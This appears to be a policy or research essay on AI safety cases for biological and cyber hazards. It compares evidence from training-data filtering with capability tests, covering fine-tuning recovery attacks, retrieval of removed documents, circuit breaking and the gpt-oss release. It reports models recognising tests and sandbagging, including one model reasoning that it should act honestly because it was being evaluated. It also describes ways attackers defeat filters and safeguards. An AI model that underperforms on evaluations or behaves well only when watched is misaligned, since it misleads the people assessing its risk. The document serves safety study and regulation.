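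Fine-tuning also takes skill, and Maiwald and colleagues note that some people may not be able to fine-tune a language model at all. But lack of skill is the same kind of obstacle as the price of computation, and with open-weight models, only one capable person needs to overcome it.

A developer that filters its training data ends up with a sorted collection of everything the filter removed, which is the best available material for undoing the filter. O'Brien and colleagues decided not to release theirs. Rathi and Radford think a closed-model developer could train the removed material back into a version for trusted users at reasonable cost, while an adversary would find this quite expensive. Both would need the same computation, so the difference comes from their budgets and their access to the documents. A safety case that relies on data being scarce should therefore explain where the removed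 collection is and who can read it, or confirm that the developer has deleted it.

### Controls on access to data

If recovery needs data that is public, one response is to restrict access to the most dangerous data. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) argue for such measures in *Securing dual-use pathogen data of concern*. Maiwald and colleagues consider their results encouraging for these controls, since the models lost little ability on the viral groups that stayed in the training data. Controls on a short list of viral families might therefore limit models' abilities on those families without much harm to research on others.

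Such controls would make exclusion a stronger safeguard, because an attacker would have to steal the sequences, persuade a custodian to hand them over, or produce them in a laboratory before fine-tuning a model on them. Without the controls, about $80 of fine-tuning can bring a filtered open-weight model level with its unfiltered counterpart, at least for proteins of the size tested. The controls also depend on filtering, because restricting a dataset achieves little if a freely available model has already learned from it.

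Controls on data would come too late for anything already published, since nobody can recall the copies of a public database. New data, such as future measurements of how mutations change a dangerous virus, is easier to control. But the experiment with non-viral measurements shows that even perfect control of viral data would not remove the part of the ability that models can learn from other data.

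### Stating inability as a recovery cost

An inability argument for an open-weight model has to hold after fine-tuning, and evidence from protein models suggests that a very small amount of money spent on fine-tuning can be enough to defeat it. A developer can instead defend a claim about how much it would cost to restore the ability.

A successful attack sets an upper limit on the cost of recovery, because anyone could repeat it. The protein study therefore shows that recovery in its models costs at most about $80 plus the cost of data. The failed attack in *Deep Ignorance* doesn't set a lower limit, because it shows only that one method needs a larger budget, and another method might need a smaller one. A developer should leave a wide margin between the budget of the largest failed attack and the budget it expects attackers to have.

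A claim that reflects all this might read as follows. The letters stand for values that the developer would fill in.

> The weights with fingerprint W score s on test T, and the safety case treats a score of S or more as dangerous. Testers with full access to the excluded documents tried every method on list M. The cheapest method that reached S used D tokens, C dollars of computation and E days of expert work. The testers estimate that an outsider would pay Q dollars for suitable data. Training on the same number of permitted tokens from neighbouring subjects raised the score to n. The developer will repeat these tests by date Y, or sooner if someone publishes a cheaper method.

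If no fine-tuning method reached the target score S, the developer should report the largest budget the testers tried, without presenting it as the amount needed for recovery. The developer should set S at the score where the model becomes dangerous, even if the matching model trained on unfiltered data scores higher, because an attacker doesn't need to restore the full capability if part of it is enough.

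The same numbers would support different decisions for different models. For a closed model that customers can't fine-tune, C and Q matter only if someone steals the weights. A developer with a fine-tuning service can use D to limit customers' training to well below the smallest amount that worked, and n to decide whether permitted data needs a limit too. For an open-weight model, the sum of C, Q and the expert's pay has to exceed what anyone would spend to restore the knowledge, which it doesn't at $80 and with public data.

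The cost of using another model also limits how much protection a high recovery cost gives. On the strict version of WMDP-Bio, O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scores about 43%, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model of similar size, scores about 65%. An attacker has no reason to spend even $50 restoring the filtered version of the weaker model when the stronger one is free. A high recovery cost therefore protects the public only if the filtered model would otherwise be among the most capable that an attacker could get.

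## Documents supplied while the model is in use

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so anyone who compares fingerprints can see that the old certificate no longer applies. Connecting a model to a search tool does not change the weights. Suppose a developer releases a filtered chatbot in January and adds web search in March. The fingerprint still matches and the certificate is still true, but users can now get answers based on documents that the filter removed. Uploaded files, connected databases and text that users paste into the conversation can also supply the removed material.

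### Why a filtered model can use a text it never saw

A language model predicts each token from the tokens before it, so a passage in its input affects the answer whether or not the passage was in the training data. To use the passage, the model has to find the relevant sentence, connect it to the question and restate it. It can learn to do this from court reports or football news, and a filter aimed at biology removes almost none of that text.

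Developers want to keep a model's ability to use the documents it is given, since a chatbot that can't read a document is of little use. O'Brien and colleagues tested this ability with LAMBADA, in which a model predicts the last word of a passage, a word people can guess only after reading the whole passage. It was one of the general tests on which they saw no apparent loss from filtering the training data.

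### The open-book experiment

To test how supplied text affects a filtered model, O'Brien and colleagues took the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers from the WMDP-Bio forget set and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question from each. They wanted questions that an expert could answer from memory, other people would find hard, and anyone could answer after reading the abstract. The models took the test both without the abstract (closed-book) and with it in their input (open-book).

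The filtered models had little of this knowledge in their weights, but like the unfiltered model, they did well on the open-book test. Long fine-tuning had not brought them level with the unfiltered model, but a single abstract was enough for them to answer the question based on it.

The researchers' description of the questions doesn't quite match their instructions to Claude, which were to write a challenging, PhD-level question that takes deep understanding and solid background knowledge, even with the paper at hand. If the questions were trivial to answer from the abstract, the experiment shows that filtered models can look things up. If they needed real background knowledge, the filtered models must have kept a good deal of it, and the filter removed less than the closed-book scores suggest. Biologists could settle this by sorting the questions by how much background they require and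 comparing the filtered and unfiltered models on those that require the most.

The experiment was also easier than real use in one respect, because the researchers gave each model exactly the right abstract, so it never had to search for a source, judge its relevance or combine it with others. But these were small models without instruction training, and a large commercial model can read far more text and follow it better. The result is strong evidence that filtering doesn't stop a model from looking up a supplied fact, but it provides little evidence about harder uses of supplied documents.

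### What circuit breaking adds

Circuit breaking limited the models' use of the supplied abstracts in the open-book test. To apply it, O'Brien and colleagues attached small add-ons to six layers of the finished model. They trained the add-ons to leave the model's activations (the numbers that a layer computes as it reads) unchanged on harmless passages, and to push the activations at right angles to their original direction on harmful passages, so that information encoded in that direction is lost.

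Filtering and circuit breaking together also resisted an attack in which the researchers put 16 solved example questions in the prompt. Circuit breaking alone resisted this attack better than filtering alone did.

Circuit breaking can't distinguish a terrorist from a hospital's infection-control team, so it would probably interfere if the team pasted in a paper about an outbreak.

Fine-tuning undoes circuit breaking, so the value of circuit breaking depends on who can fine-tune the model. If customers can't fine-tune a closed model, an attacker can supply text but can't remove the circuit breaking, so the two defences together give some protection. If the developer sells fine-tuning, a customer could disable the circuit breaking by accident while training the model on contracts, so the developer would have to repeat the open-book test on each fine-tuned version. With open weights, anyone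 can fine-tune the model and supply the text, and none of the defences withstood that combination. In their blog post, O'Brien and colleagues write that suppressing knowledge after training is plausibly effective only when users reach the model through interfaces that the developer monitors.

### Whether search already supplies the document

Kyle O'Brien has backed away from the footnote in *Deep Ignorance* that argues people could use the search tool themselves, but the argument is right about looking up facts. If someone can find a paper and read the relevant sentence, a model that finds it for them saves only a few minutes.

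The argument does not cover the help people need after they have found the document. Someone with a boiler's service manual may still need help understanding its terms, reconciling it with the pump's manual, or working out which fault is causing the noise. A model trained on neither manual might help with all three once both are in its input.

Two studies from 2026 compared people who had the internet with people who had both the internet and language models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices up to 13 hours per task. The available models included Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports. Accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them, or roughly three and a half times. The researchers describe novices with models as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio.

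On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, novices with models scored 0.277 and novices with only the internet scored 0.051. Experts with internet access but no models scored 0.222. The large gap between the two groups of novices suggests that search alone did not give novices what they needed.

One task in the study comes close to testing the footnote's argument directly. Participants in both groups received the key paper at the start, and the group with models did no better (0.534 against 0.582). Zhang and colleagues suggest that supplying the paper changed the task from finding literature to interpreting it. The result supports the argument only weakly, because the task had about 15 participants, the researchers accidentally left out a required part of the instructions, the models sometimes refused to help, and the models did not receive the paper.

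It is also unclear which kind of help mattered. Of the participants with models, 35% said explanations of concepts were most useful, 25% said finding information and 12% said spotting errors. But when the researchers analysed the written answers, they found that major error corrections became much more common with models, while independent explanation did not change significantly.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted five tasks that together represent the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with access to LLMs (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

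So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also had higher completion rates at 21 of 22 monitored steps. The trial therefore makes a very large uplift from mid-2025 models unlikely for novices doing hands-on work. It is much less informative about experienced users or the more capable models released since.

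Neither study used filtered models, so some of the uplift came from knowledge that a filter might have removed. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often beat novices who had their help. On a test of molecular biology methods, for instance, models alone scored 0.492, compared with 0.253 for assisted novices. The models were given simple prompts, so much of their advantage probably came from what they had learned in training. A filtered model with a search tool would presumably lose part of that advantage, which favours exclusion.

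To measure how much of the uplift survives filtering, researchers could give three groups of novices the same tasks in a harmless subject. One group would have only the internet, another would also have an unfiltered model with search, and the third would instead have an otherwise identical filtered model with search. If the groups' success rates are I, U and F, the surviving share is (F − I) / (U − I). With rates of 5%, 17% and 11%, for example, half of the uplift would survive. A developer whose model has web access needs this number more than a closed-book score, and researchers should measure it separately for lookup, explanation, synthesis and troubleshooting.

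### Restricted databases for trusted users

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a restricted database for closed models, which would make constructive use of a filtered model's ability to use documents it is given. Software around the model would check who is asking before retrieving anything. A vaccine researcher and a member of the public would use the same weights, but only the researcher's questions would retrieve sensitive papers.

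This arrangement suits an exclusion claim because one certificate covers the model both groups use. The developer can also revoke a person's access immediately, add papers without retraining, and record every passage a user retrieves.

However, the restriction protects little if ordinary users have unfiltered web search, because most of the documents that a filter removes from a web crawl are public. The developer would have to screen search results as well. The database would also gather sensitive material in one place, where an insider or a hacker could copy it. Circuit breaking would interfere with the trusted use, so the developer would have to leave it out of the researchers' version, which would then have different weights.

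The filtered model may also be a poor research assistant. Noticing that two papers contradict each other is much harder than answering a question from one abstract, and specialists do it partly by remembering hundreds of other papers. Until someone tests filtered models on that kind of work, it is hard to know whether scientists would accept a filtered model supplied with documents.

### Modular pretraining

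Modular pretraining instead gives trusted users a model that has learned the subject. In Roland and colleagues' version, called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), every layer of the network has a small added module for each sensitive subject. During training, a batch of virology text passes through both the core network and the virology module. The batch always updates the module but only sometimes updates the core (half of the time in their main experiment with real data). Most of the virology knowledge should therefore collect in the module, which the developer can switch off for ordinary users.

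In a model with 800 million weights and four modules, switching a module off closely matched data filtering. Four modules allow 16 combinations of subjects from one training run, whereas filtering needs a separate run for each combination. GRAM also works better when labels are missing. When the researchers labelled only half of the training data, the filtered models predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model that had completed 85% of its training, compared with 60% for GRAM. GRAM may therefore help when a hazard classifier misses many documents, although the error rates considered earlier are far lower than half.

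Modular models with a module removed also resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtered ones, but the researchers used only about half a million tokens per subject, roughly 600 times fewer than in the *Deep Ignorance* attack. They describe this as a limited adversary and expect that more fine-tuning data would partly restore the removed knowledge. Their open questions include whether later instruction training would weaken the separation between modules and whether the results hold for models with more than 5 billion weights.

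As with Anthropic's removable slice of weights, a developer who uses this method can't claim exclusion. Nor can it claim that the core weights are free of the hazardous documents' influence. Hazardous batches sometimes update the core directly. The researchers also switched on a random module for a fifth of the ordinary batches, so what the module had learned could affect how the core changed. Setting both rates to zero would allow a stronger claim, but would probably make the modules less capable and the core less stable when a module is switched on.

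| Design | Location of the sensitive knowledge | Does an exclusion claim cover the model that trusted users get? | What someone who steals its weights gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model with a restricted database | Documents on the developer's servers | Yes | A filtered model |
| Filtered model and a separately trained expert version | The expert version's weights | No | The knowledge |
| Modular pretraining | Removable modules | No | The knowledge, unless the modules are stored separately |

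Roland and colleagues measured how well their models predict text and did not focus on how the models use supplied documents. With its virology module off, a modular model behaves much like a filtered one, so it could presumably still use a virology paper that a user pasted in. Modular pretraining helps more with serving trusted scientists than with the risk from supplied documents.

### What a safety case must add about tools, inputs and logs

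Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *Second Key Update*, a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, place data filtering among the safeguards that developers apply during training, separate from the classifiers and monitors that operate during use. A safety case that infers "the deployed system cannot supply the knowledge" from "the weights lack the knowledge" depends on the safeguards that operate during use, and a training record contains no evidence about them.

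A safety case should therefore list every route by which text can reach the model, including search, file uploads, connected databases, memory of earlier conversations, and other AI models that it can consult. If one of those models is unfiltered, it can supply knowledge that the filtered model lacks. The list must also be part of the case's scope, so that adding a tool such as web search triggers a new review, just as further training would.

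For each route, the developer has to show what happens to hazardous text before it reaches the model. The classifier that screened the training data is a natural choice for screening search results and uploads, but it needs new tests. A user can photograph a page, split a paper across ten messages or paste in a translation, and the classifier's recall on web pages is weak evidence of its recall on any of these. The developer should also run an open-book test on the system as deployed, with its tools connected and its safeguards on.

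Developers need logs because screening will sometimes fail. Bengio and colleagues report that skilled attackers get past developers' safeguards about half of the time if they have ten attempts. These attacks use specially written inputs, so the figure is only a rough guide to screening for biology. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed about 7% of the time. An attacker whom the developer stopped after three attempts would then succeed about 19% of the time, while one with a hundred attempts would almost certainly succeed. A safety case that relies on monitoring should therefore state what the developer records, how long it keeps the records, how quickly someone reviews an alert, and how it links several accounts to one person.

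These safeguards also need evidence. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants with access to models gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards while working on biology questions relevant to misuse.

The developer of an open-weight model can't offer any of this evidence, because it doesn't control which tools people connect or what text they supply, and it sees no logs. In its safety case, it has to assume that a user will give the model every relevant public document. Exclusion then supports only a claim about how much a person gains from a model that has no prior knowledge of the subject but can read about it, and the developer has to measure that gain with the documents supplied.

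## Provenance evidence compared with capability tests

A training record doesn't show what a filtered model can do after someone fine-tunes it or gives it a paper that the filter removed, so the developer has to test for that. Developers already rely mostly on tests when they argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability. But test scores also mislead, in different ways, so a regulator who receives both kinds of evidence has to decide how far to trust each.

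### Building an inability case from tests

The cyber template by Goemans and colleagues shows how the test-based argument works. It is an inability argument, which the developer builds in four stages:

1. The developer lists risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, the AI model helps a technical non-expert to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice" could, the next level of attacker up.
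2. For each risk model, the developer chooses proxy tasks and a pass mark. The example uses one set of exercises in finding vulnerabilities and another in exploiting them. They are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to retrieve a hidden string from a computer system.
3. The developer runs the tests. The model can work alone, work with some help from an evaluator, or assist human volunteers. Its scores have to stay below the pass mark in every setup.
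4. The developer argues that the testers brought out the model's full ability, so that the low scores reflect low ability.

The pass mark has to separate one level of attacker from the next, so evaluators need to know how non-experts and apprentices score using only internet search. Goemans and colleagues would prefer to measure this by testing people, although volunteers may not try as hard as real attackers.

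For the last stage, the template divides possible failures into prosaic under-elicitation, in which the testers don't try hard enough, and sandbagging, in which the model deliberately does badly. To guard against under-elicitation, testers should keep improving the prompts, tools and fine-tuning until more effort brings little gain, and follow public leaderboards for new techniques. Independent reviewers should then read the transcripts. The template also lists two defeaters that testers can't remove by being more diligent. People who discover a better technique may keep it to themselves, and a state may hold a private collection of vulnerabilities that makes better training material than anything the testers have. The template proposes a cautious pass mark to address both.

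Tests only cover known kinds of attack. The developer promises to monitor for novel attacks, revise the safety case when they appear and take the system offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring may be too slow to catch harm from open models, which nobody can take offline. An open-weight developer who uses the template therefore loses much of the support for this part of the argument and has to rely more on the tests.

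I also question the advice to evaluate at least the "easiest" risk models, which assumes that an AI model that can't enable those is unlikely to cause high concern elsewhere.

Those risk models are ranked by how much skill they require of people. An AI model that can't guide a novice through a whole attack might still save a skilled team weeks on a single step.

### How a low score can mislead

Capability tests can greatly underestimate a model's knowledge if they fail to elicit it. Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b on long-form questions about biological threats, on which human experts score about 20%. The released version scored zero because it refused to answer. After the researchers trained it to stop refusing and to do better at biology, it scored above the experts. A safety case that cited the zero would have mistaken the model's refusal for a lack of knowledge.

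Refusals are easy to spot, but it is harder to know whether another method could raise the score of a model that does attempt the task. In cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues tried several further techniques, and none raised the score by more than four percentage points. That looks like the point of diminishing returns at which the template would let testers stop, but the result covers only the techniques tried. Wallace and colleagues list simple tools and small training sets among the reasons they might have missed some ability, and in the model card OpenAI describes its capture-the-flag scores as likely lower bounds.

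Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, write that tests in which evaluators tamper with the model give "tighter upper bounds" on what attackers could extract. Strictly speaking, such a test can raise only the lower bound, because a failed attack does not show that other attacks would fail.

Statistics don't support the argument either. If an engineer tests 300 randomly chosen bolts and none breaks, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the bolts are defective. Three hundred failed attacks on a model don't justify a similar conclusion, because attackers don't choose methods at random. They look for one that works, and they can then publish it.

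Another problem is that models may recognize tests and deliberately underperform, which is called sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues called sandbagging hypothetical and thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. Tse and colleagues now report that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined a version of Meta's Muse Spark shortly before its 2026 launch and found the highest rate of test recognition it had observed. The model often identified scenarios as "alignment traps" and reasoned that it should behave honestly because someone was evaluating it.

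That finding weakens tests of disposition more than tests of ability. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a training method cut the measured risk of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. If a model can tell when it is being watched, part of such a drop could come from the model behaving better only under observation. An inability test is affected only if the model reacts by performing worse. Goemans and colleagues argue that fine-tuning makes this difficult, because a scheming model could not evade it without a sudden jump in capabilities, which testers can watch for across a family of models. Tests that rely on prompts alone are therefore now weak evidence of inability in a capable model, and tests that include thorough fine-tuning are stronger evidence.

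Scores also depend on how the evaluators treat cheating. Suppose a model with a web browser attempts 100 tasks, solves 40 without cheating, finds the answers to 20 online and fails the other 40. Its score is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluators discard those 20 tasks. For its biology and cybersecurity tests, OpenAI blocked websites that contained the answers. In some biology tests it also used a classifier to flag cheating, and people checked what it flagged. These measures make sense for testing the model's own ability, but a real attacker can visit the blocked sites, and for a filtered model, looking up the missing document is the obvious way around the filter. A safety case should report the score both with cheating blocked and with it allowed.

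Multiple-choice tests have shortcuts too. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. A model that scores 50% knows about a third of the answers if it guesses blindly on the rest, but only about 7% if it chooses the longest option on the rest.

In an inability argument, inflated scores make a model look more dangerous than it is, but they can still produce false assurance when a developer compares models. Suppose an old open-weight model scores 46% through the shortcut alone, and a new one scores 46% by knowing 28% of the answers and guessing blindly at the rest. From these scores, the developer could conclude that releasing the new model adds nothing, although it knows far more.

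### Process evidence and product evidence

Safety engineers have long separated process evidence about how something was made, such as design reviews, coding rules and staff training, from product evidence, such as test results for the finished engine or program. A food manufacturer can use either kind to support a claim that its biscuits contain no nuts, by showing that no nuts entered the factory or by testing the biscuits.

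A training record is stronger than most process evidence because the fingerprint ties it to one particular set of weights, whereas a certificate that a company follows good practice is weak evidence about any single product. But a training record is weaker evidence of absence than a nut-free ingredient list, because flour and sugar never turn into nuts, while a model can sometimes work out a missing fact from the documents that remain.

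Feakins and colleagues argue that safety cases for AI rely too much on testing the finished system. They compare AI with aerospace, where a plane is safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout its development, and not crashing in tests is only part of the evidence. They want the safety case to start with the design and continue until the developer retires the system. They say that Goemans and colleagues, among others, cover development only briefly. This is a fair description of the template by Goemans and colleagues, although they list development logs as possible evidence and expect later safety cases to inform decisions about training.

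They also object that the template supports its claim about novel attacks directly with evidence, such as a monitoring plan, without an argument connecting the two. The same criticism would apply to a developer who cited a training certificate for the claim "this model can't help with biological weapons" without explaining how the certificate supports it.

Safety engineers first try to eliminate a hazard. If they can't, they reduce its likelihood or severity, and a named person decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Feakins and colleagues apply this sequence to chemical and biological weapons. Citing Anthropic's filtering study, they trace the dangerous ability to pretraining data on relevant topics, and they conclude that the scale of the data makes it impossible to remove the hazard completely. They then turn to safety training to reduce the remaining risk. Their worked example discusses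 filtering only briefly, although filtering is the closest a developer can get to elimination. The closed-book scores in *Deep Ignorance* suggest that filtering can nearly eliminate hazardous factual knowledge from a small model.

The aerospace comparison has a limit. An engineer who thickens a wing spar can calculate how much more load it will bear, so a record of that decision is good evidence about the wing. Tse and colleagues point out that researchers have not yet established which training content leads to which capabilities. Without that knowledge, developers need test results as well as a record of the documents they removed to show what the removal achieved.

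### The two kinds of evidence side by side

The costs in the table are examples from studies of very different sizes, so they only indicate the range.

| | Provenance evidence | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|
| What it observes | The data and training steps that produced one set of weights | What a model does on chosen tasks, under conditions the testers chose |
| Errors that give false assurance | The hazard criterion misses documents, the developer hides training steps, or the model infers the excluded facts | The testers elicit too little, the model holds back, or the tasks leave out the dangerous ability |
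| Dependence on the model's behaviour | None, except where the model wrote its own training text | Complete, although fine-tuning leaves the model less room to hold back |
| Who can check it | A verifier with access to the signed records and, usually, the training data | Anyone who has the weights; for a closed model, people the developer admits |
| Cost | Up to 19% more training time in trials on small models, plus the cost of running the classifier | From about $50 of computation for one attack on a small model to a budget of millions of dollars for a frontier one, plus experts' time |
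| What makes it expire | Further training; new tools leave it true but less relevant | Further training, new tools or a better elicitation method |

Anyone can test an open-weight model years after its release, but a training record has to be made during the run. Safety cases for existing public models without such records will therefore have to rely on tests.

Capability test results can become obsolete when someone discovers a better way to fine-tune or prompt a model. A claim that data was excluded from training would still be true, although the discovery may make the missing knowledge easier to restore. This difference is probably the best reason to want both kinds of evidence.

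Having both provenance evidence and a capability test helps less if they share a mistake. This can happen when the data filter and the test draw on the same papers, as they do in *Deep Ignorance*. A regulator could reduce this risk by having different people write the hazard criterion and the test.

### What the gpt-oss release rested on

OpenAI had both kinds of evidence when it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It had filtered the pretraining data for hazardous biology, and it had tested versions of gpt-oss-120b that its researchers had trained to be as dangerous as possible.

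OpenAI tested whether attackers could fine-tune gpt-oss to reach the company's High threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned versions did not reach High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models, and found that existing open models came close to gpt-oss on most tests.

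Both conclusions came from capability tests. OpenAI presents the filter as one of its training safeguards, but neither conclusion depends on it. Wallace and colleagues write that the test results "contributed to our decision to release the model" and describe OpenAI's risk assessment as holistic, so the filter may also have influenced the decision. It could hardly have had much influence, because their comparison with o4-mini had found no substantial effect from halving the biology data.

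The test-based argument also had weak points. It relied on OpenAI's earlier judgment that its closed model o3 was below High, and on the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally scoring lower than o3, so any mistake about o3 carries over to gpt-oss. The margin below High was probably not wide, since OpenAI was already treating a newer system, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

Small differences in these comparisons mean little. On a test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, Wallace and colleagues found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 points lower than OpenAI's frontier closed model on what appears to be the same test. Wallace and colleagues used a near-final version of gpt-oss and the model card used the released one, which may explain why the order reversed.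 Some of their margins of error are also several points wide.

Even the human benchmark is uncertain. For a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, the model card describes 54% as the experts' consensus score, while Wallace and colleagues describe it as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. The fine-tuned model scored below 54%, so the conclusion is the same either way. But the template requires pass marks that correspond to known levels of skill, and the two descriptions imply different levels.

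A more serious gap is that the simulated attacker, who had technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, did not train the model on the documents the filter had removed. Wallace and colleagues list this as a limitation and say that further pretraining on those documents might have improved the model more than their method did.

The omission is striking because restoring the documents is the obvious attack on a filtered model, and OpenAI was in a good position to try it. The attacker's budget of a million dollars would also have paid for about a sixth of the original pretraining computation, which took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or about $6.3 million at an assumed $3 an hour.

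OpenAI shared its testing methods for review with METR and SecureBio, two organisations that evaluate AI models, and with the researcher Daniel Kang. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including 9 of the 12 marked as urgent. Its changes included adding a troubleshooting test whose questions had not appeared online and replacing an outdated version of a virology test. The model card describes no similar review of the filter. This seems to be typical, as outside experts know how to review a capability test but there is no established routine for reviewing a filter.

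### Open-weight releases in 2026

Z.AI, a Chinese developer, released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. Vetted security partners first evaluated it in controlled settings, then more users gained access, and the company published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations and release preparations. This account comes from Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI, so it isn't independent. They don't mention training data as a reason for the release.

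Their general framework gives provenance evidence and capability tests the same roles as OpenAI did. It ranks filtering among the most durable defences, but treats tests under adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before an open release. Developers then sort models by remaining risk, including the risk from maliciously fine-tuned versions, and suspend the release of any model that crosses a red line.

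In August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters. According to DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Glimmer*, Meta assessed the model under its safety framework before release and rated its chemical and biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks as moderate or lower. NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer*, a technical page for the model, lists the size of the training data and how Meta collected it as undisclosed. Outsiders can therefore test the model, but they cannot check a claim that Meta excluded hazardous material from its training data.

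Muse Glimmer also raises a problem for exclusion claims in general. DataNorth reports that Meta pretrained it by logit distillation from the larger Muse Spark, which means it learned to match the probabilities Muse Spark assigned to every possible next token. Those probabilities contain more information than the text itself, and a classifier that filters documents doesn't check them. It is unclear how much hazardous knowledge could pass between models this way, but a developer who distils a model can't rely on a clean set of documents alone and also has to show what the older model was trained on.

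Meta lists training-data filtering among the protections it builds into Muse Spark, alongside safety training and other safeguards. Its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* presents the evaluations that informed the launch. So in the OpenAI, Z.AI and Meta releases, developers use filtering to reduce risk and tests to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### When tests should lead

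Capability tests should be the main evidence for most release decisions. A regulator needs to know what people could do with the system, and a test can detect a dangerous ability whether the model learned it from a document the filter missed, inferred it or picked it up in later training. Tests also work on models with incomplete training records, which include most derivative models and any model distilled from an undocumented one.

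Capability tests should be the main evidence most clearly for open-weight models and models with search tools, because an exclusion claim doesn't cover information that other people add after training. Testers can add this information themselves, by fine-tuning the model on the excluded documents or putting them in its input, and then measure what the model can do.

A positive test result should also override a perfect training record. If a developer proves that no document on a hazardous subject entered the training run, but the model answers detailed questions on the subject correctly, the inability argument has failed, even though the proof may still be correct. If investigators discover hidden training steps, they have good reason to distrust the developer, but they still need to test the model to find out whether it is dangerous.

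The main objection to capability tests is that none can show how dangerous a model could become. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that it remains unclear how to estimate a model's worst-case behaviour rigorously under realistic tampering. A cautious developer can leave a wide safety margin and repeat the tests as methods improve. However, if a later test shows that an open-weight model is more dangerous than the developer estimated, the developer can't withdraw the weights.

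### When provenance should lead

The case for relying on provenance is strongest where testing is impossible or no longer informative. Before a training run there is no model to test, but a developer deciding whether to start the run can examine the planned dataset, measure the filter's recall, and train pairs of small models to see what the filter does. Feakins and colleagues' demand for evidence from every stage of development is most persuasive here, because a mistake in the data is much easier to fix before the run than afterwards.

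Provenance can also be the main evidence for a narrow claim about facts that nobody could derive, such as the unpublished results of a particular experiment. If the developer held the only copies and can show that none entered training, provenance is better evidence than the model's failure to answer test questions, because the model might have failed only because the testers used the wrong wording. The claim has to be limited to a closed model whose users can't obtain the documents.

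In a third case, which may become more common, models recognize tests so well that evaluators no longer trust low scores, even after fine-tuning. Training records could then become decisive because they don't depend on the model's cooperation. They would help most with large, capable models, for which verified training records don't yet exist.

Advocates of filtering can add that it makes a model harder to misuse, while a test only measures the model. This is a reason to filter whether or not anyone verifies the filtering. It is a reason to trust a particular model only if a record shows that the developer applied the filter and tests show that this type of filter works.

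A developer whose safety case relies mainly on a provenance certificate still needs to compare two models that differ only in whether their training data was filtered. Both should be as close as possible in size and design to the model the safety case covers.

A training record can also help explain a surprising test result. If a filtered model scores well on the excluded subject, investigators can search the record for the test questions. Finding them would suggest that the model had memorized the answers, and the testers could retest it with new questions. If the questions aren't there, the model probably learned the subject from documents that the filter missed or worked it out from the remaining data, and the developer has to explain which.

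## Calculating the weight of exclusion in a safety case

A regulator must combine a training record and a set of test scores into one judgement about risk. A small probability model can help by showing how far a proof of exclusion should move that judgement under different conditions. All the probabilities are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a real system.

### Three routes to dangerous help

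Suppose someone is trying to get dangerous help from a model, meaning enough help to give them real uplift. There are three routes, each with its own probability:

- **g**: the weights already hold the knowledge.
- **f**: someone restores the knowledge by fine-tuning.
- **r**: documents supplied during use give the model what it lacks.

These probabilities are degrees of belief. A g of 0.1 means that an assessor who has seen the evidence thinks there is a 10% chance that the weights hold the knowledge, not that one question in ten gets a dangerous answer.

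If the routes are independent, the probability that all three are closed is (1 − g)(1 − f)(1 − r). The probability that at least one is open is therefore:

1 − (1 − g)(1 − f)(1 − r)

A company that sells fine-tuning and connects its model to a search tool might have f = 0.3 and r = 0.4, with g = 0.5 if it doesn't filter its training data. The total is 1 − (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.79. A filter that cuts g to 0.1 lowers the total only to 0.62, and even a perfect filter would leave it at 0.58. If the company closes the other two routes, the total equals g, and the same filter cuts it from 0.5 to 0.1.

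Each point that a filter takes off g lowers the total by (1 − f)(1 − r) points. That product, the weight of exclusion, is 0.42 for this company and 1 when the other routes are closed. A certificate about training data doesn't cover f or r, so a regulator can't work out the weight from the certificate alone.

The formula also helps a developer decide what to do next. After filtering, removing the remaining g would lower the total from 0.62 to 0.58. Ending the fine-tuning service would lower it to 0.46, and keeping hazardous documents out of the model's input would lower it to 0.37.

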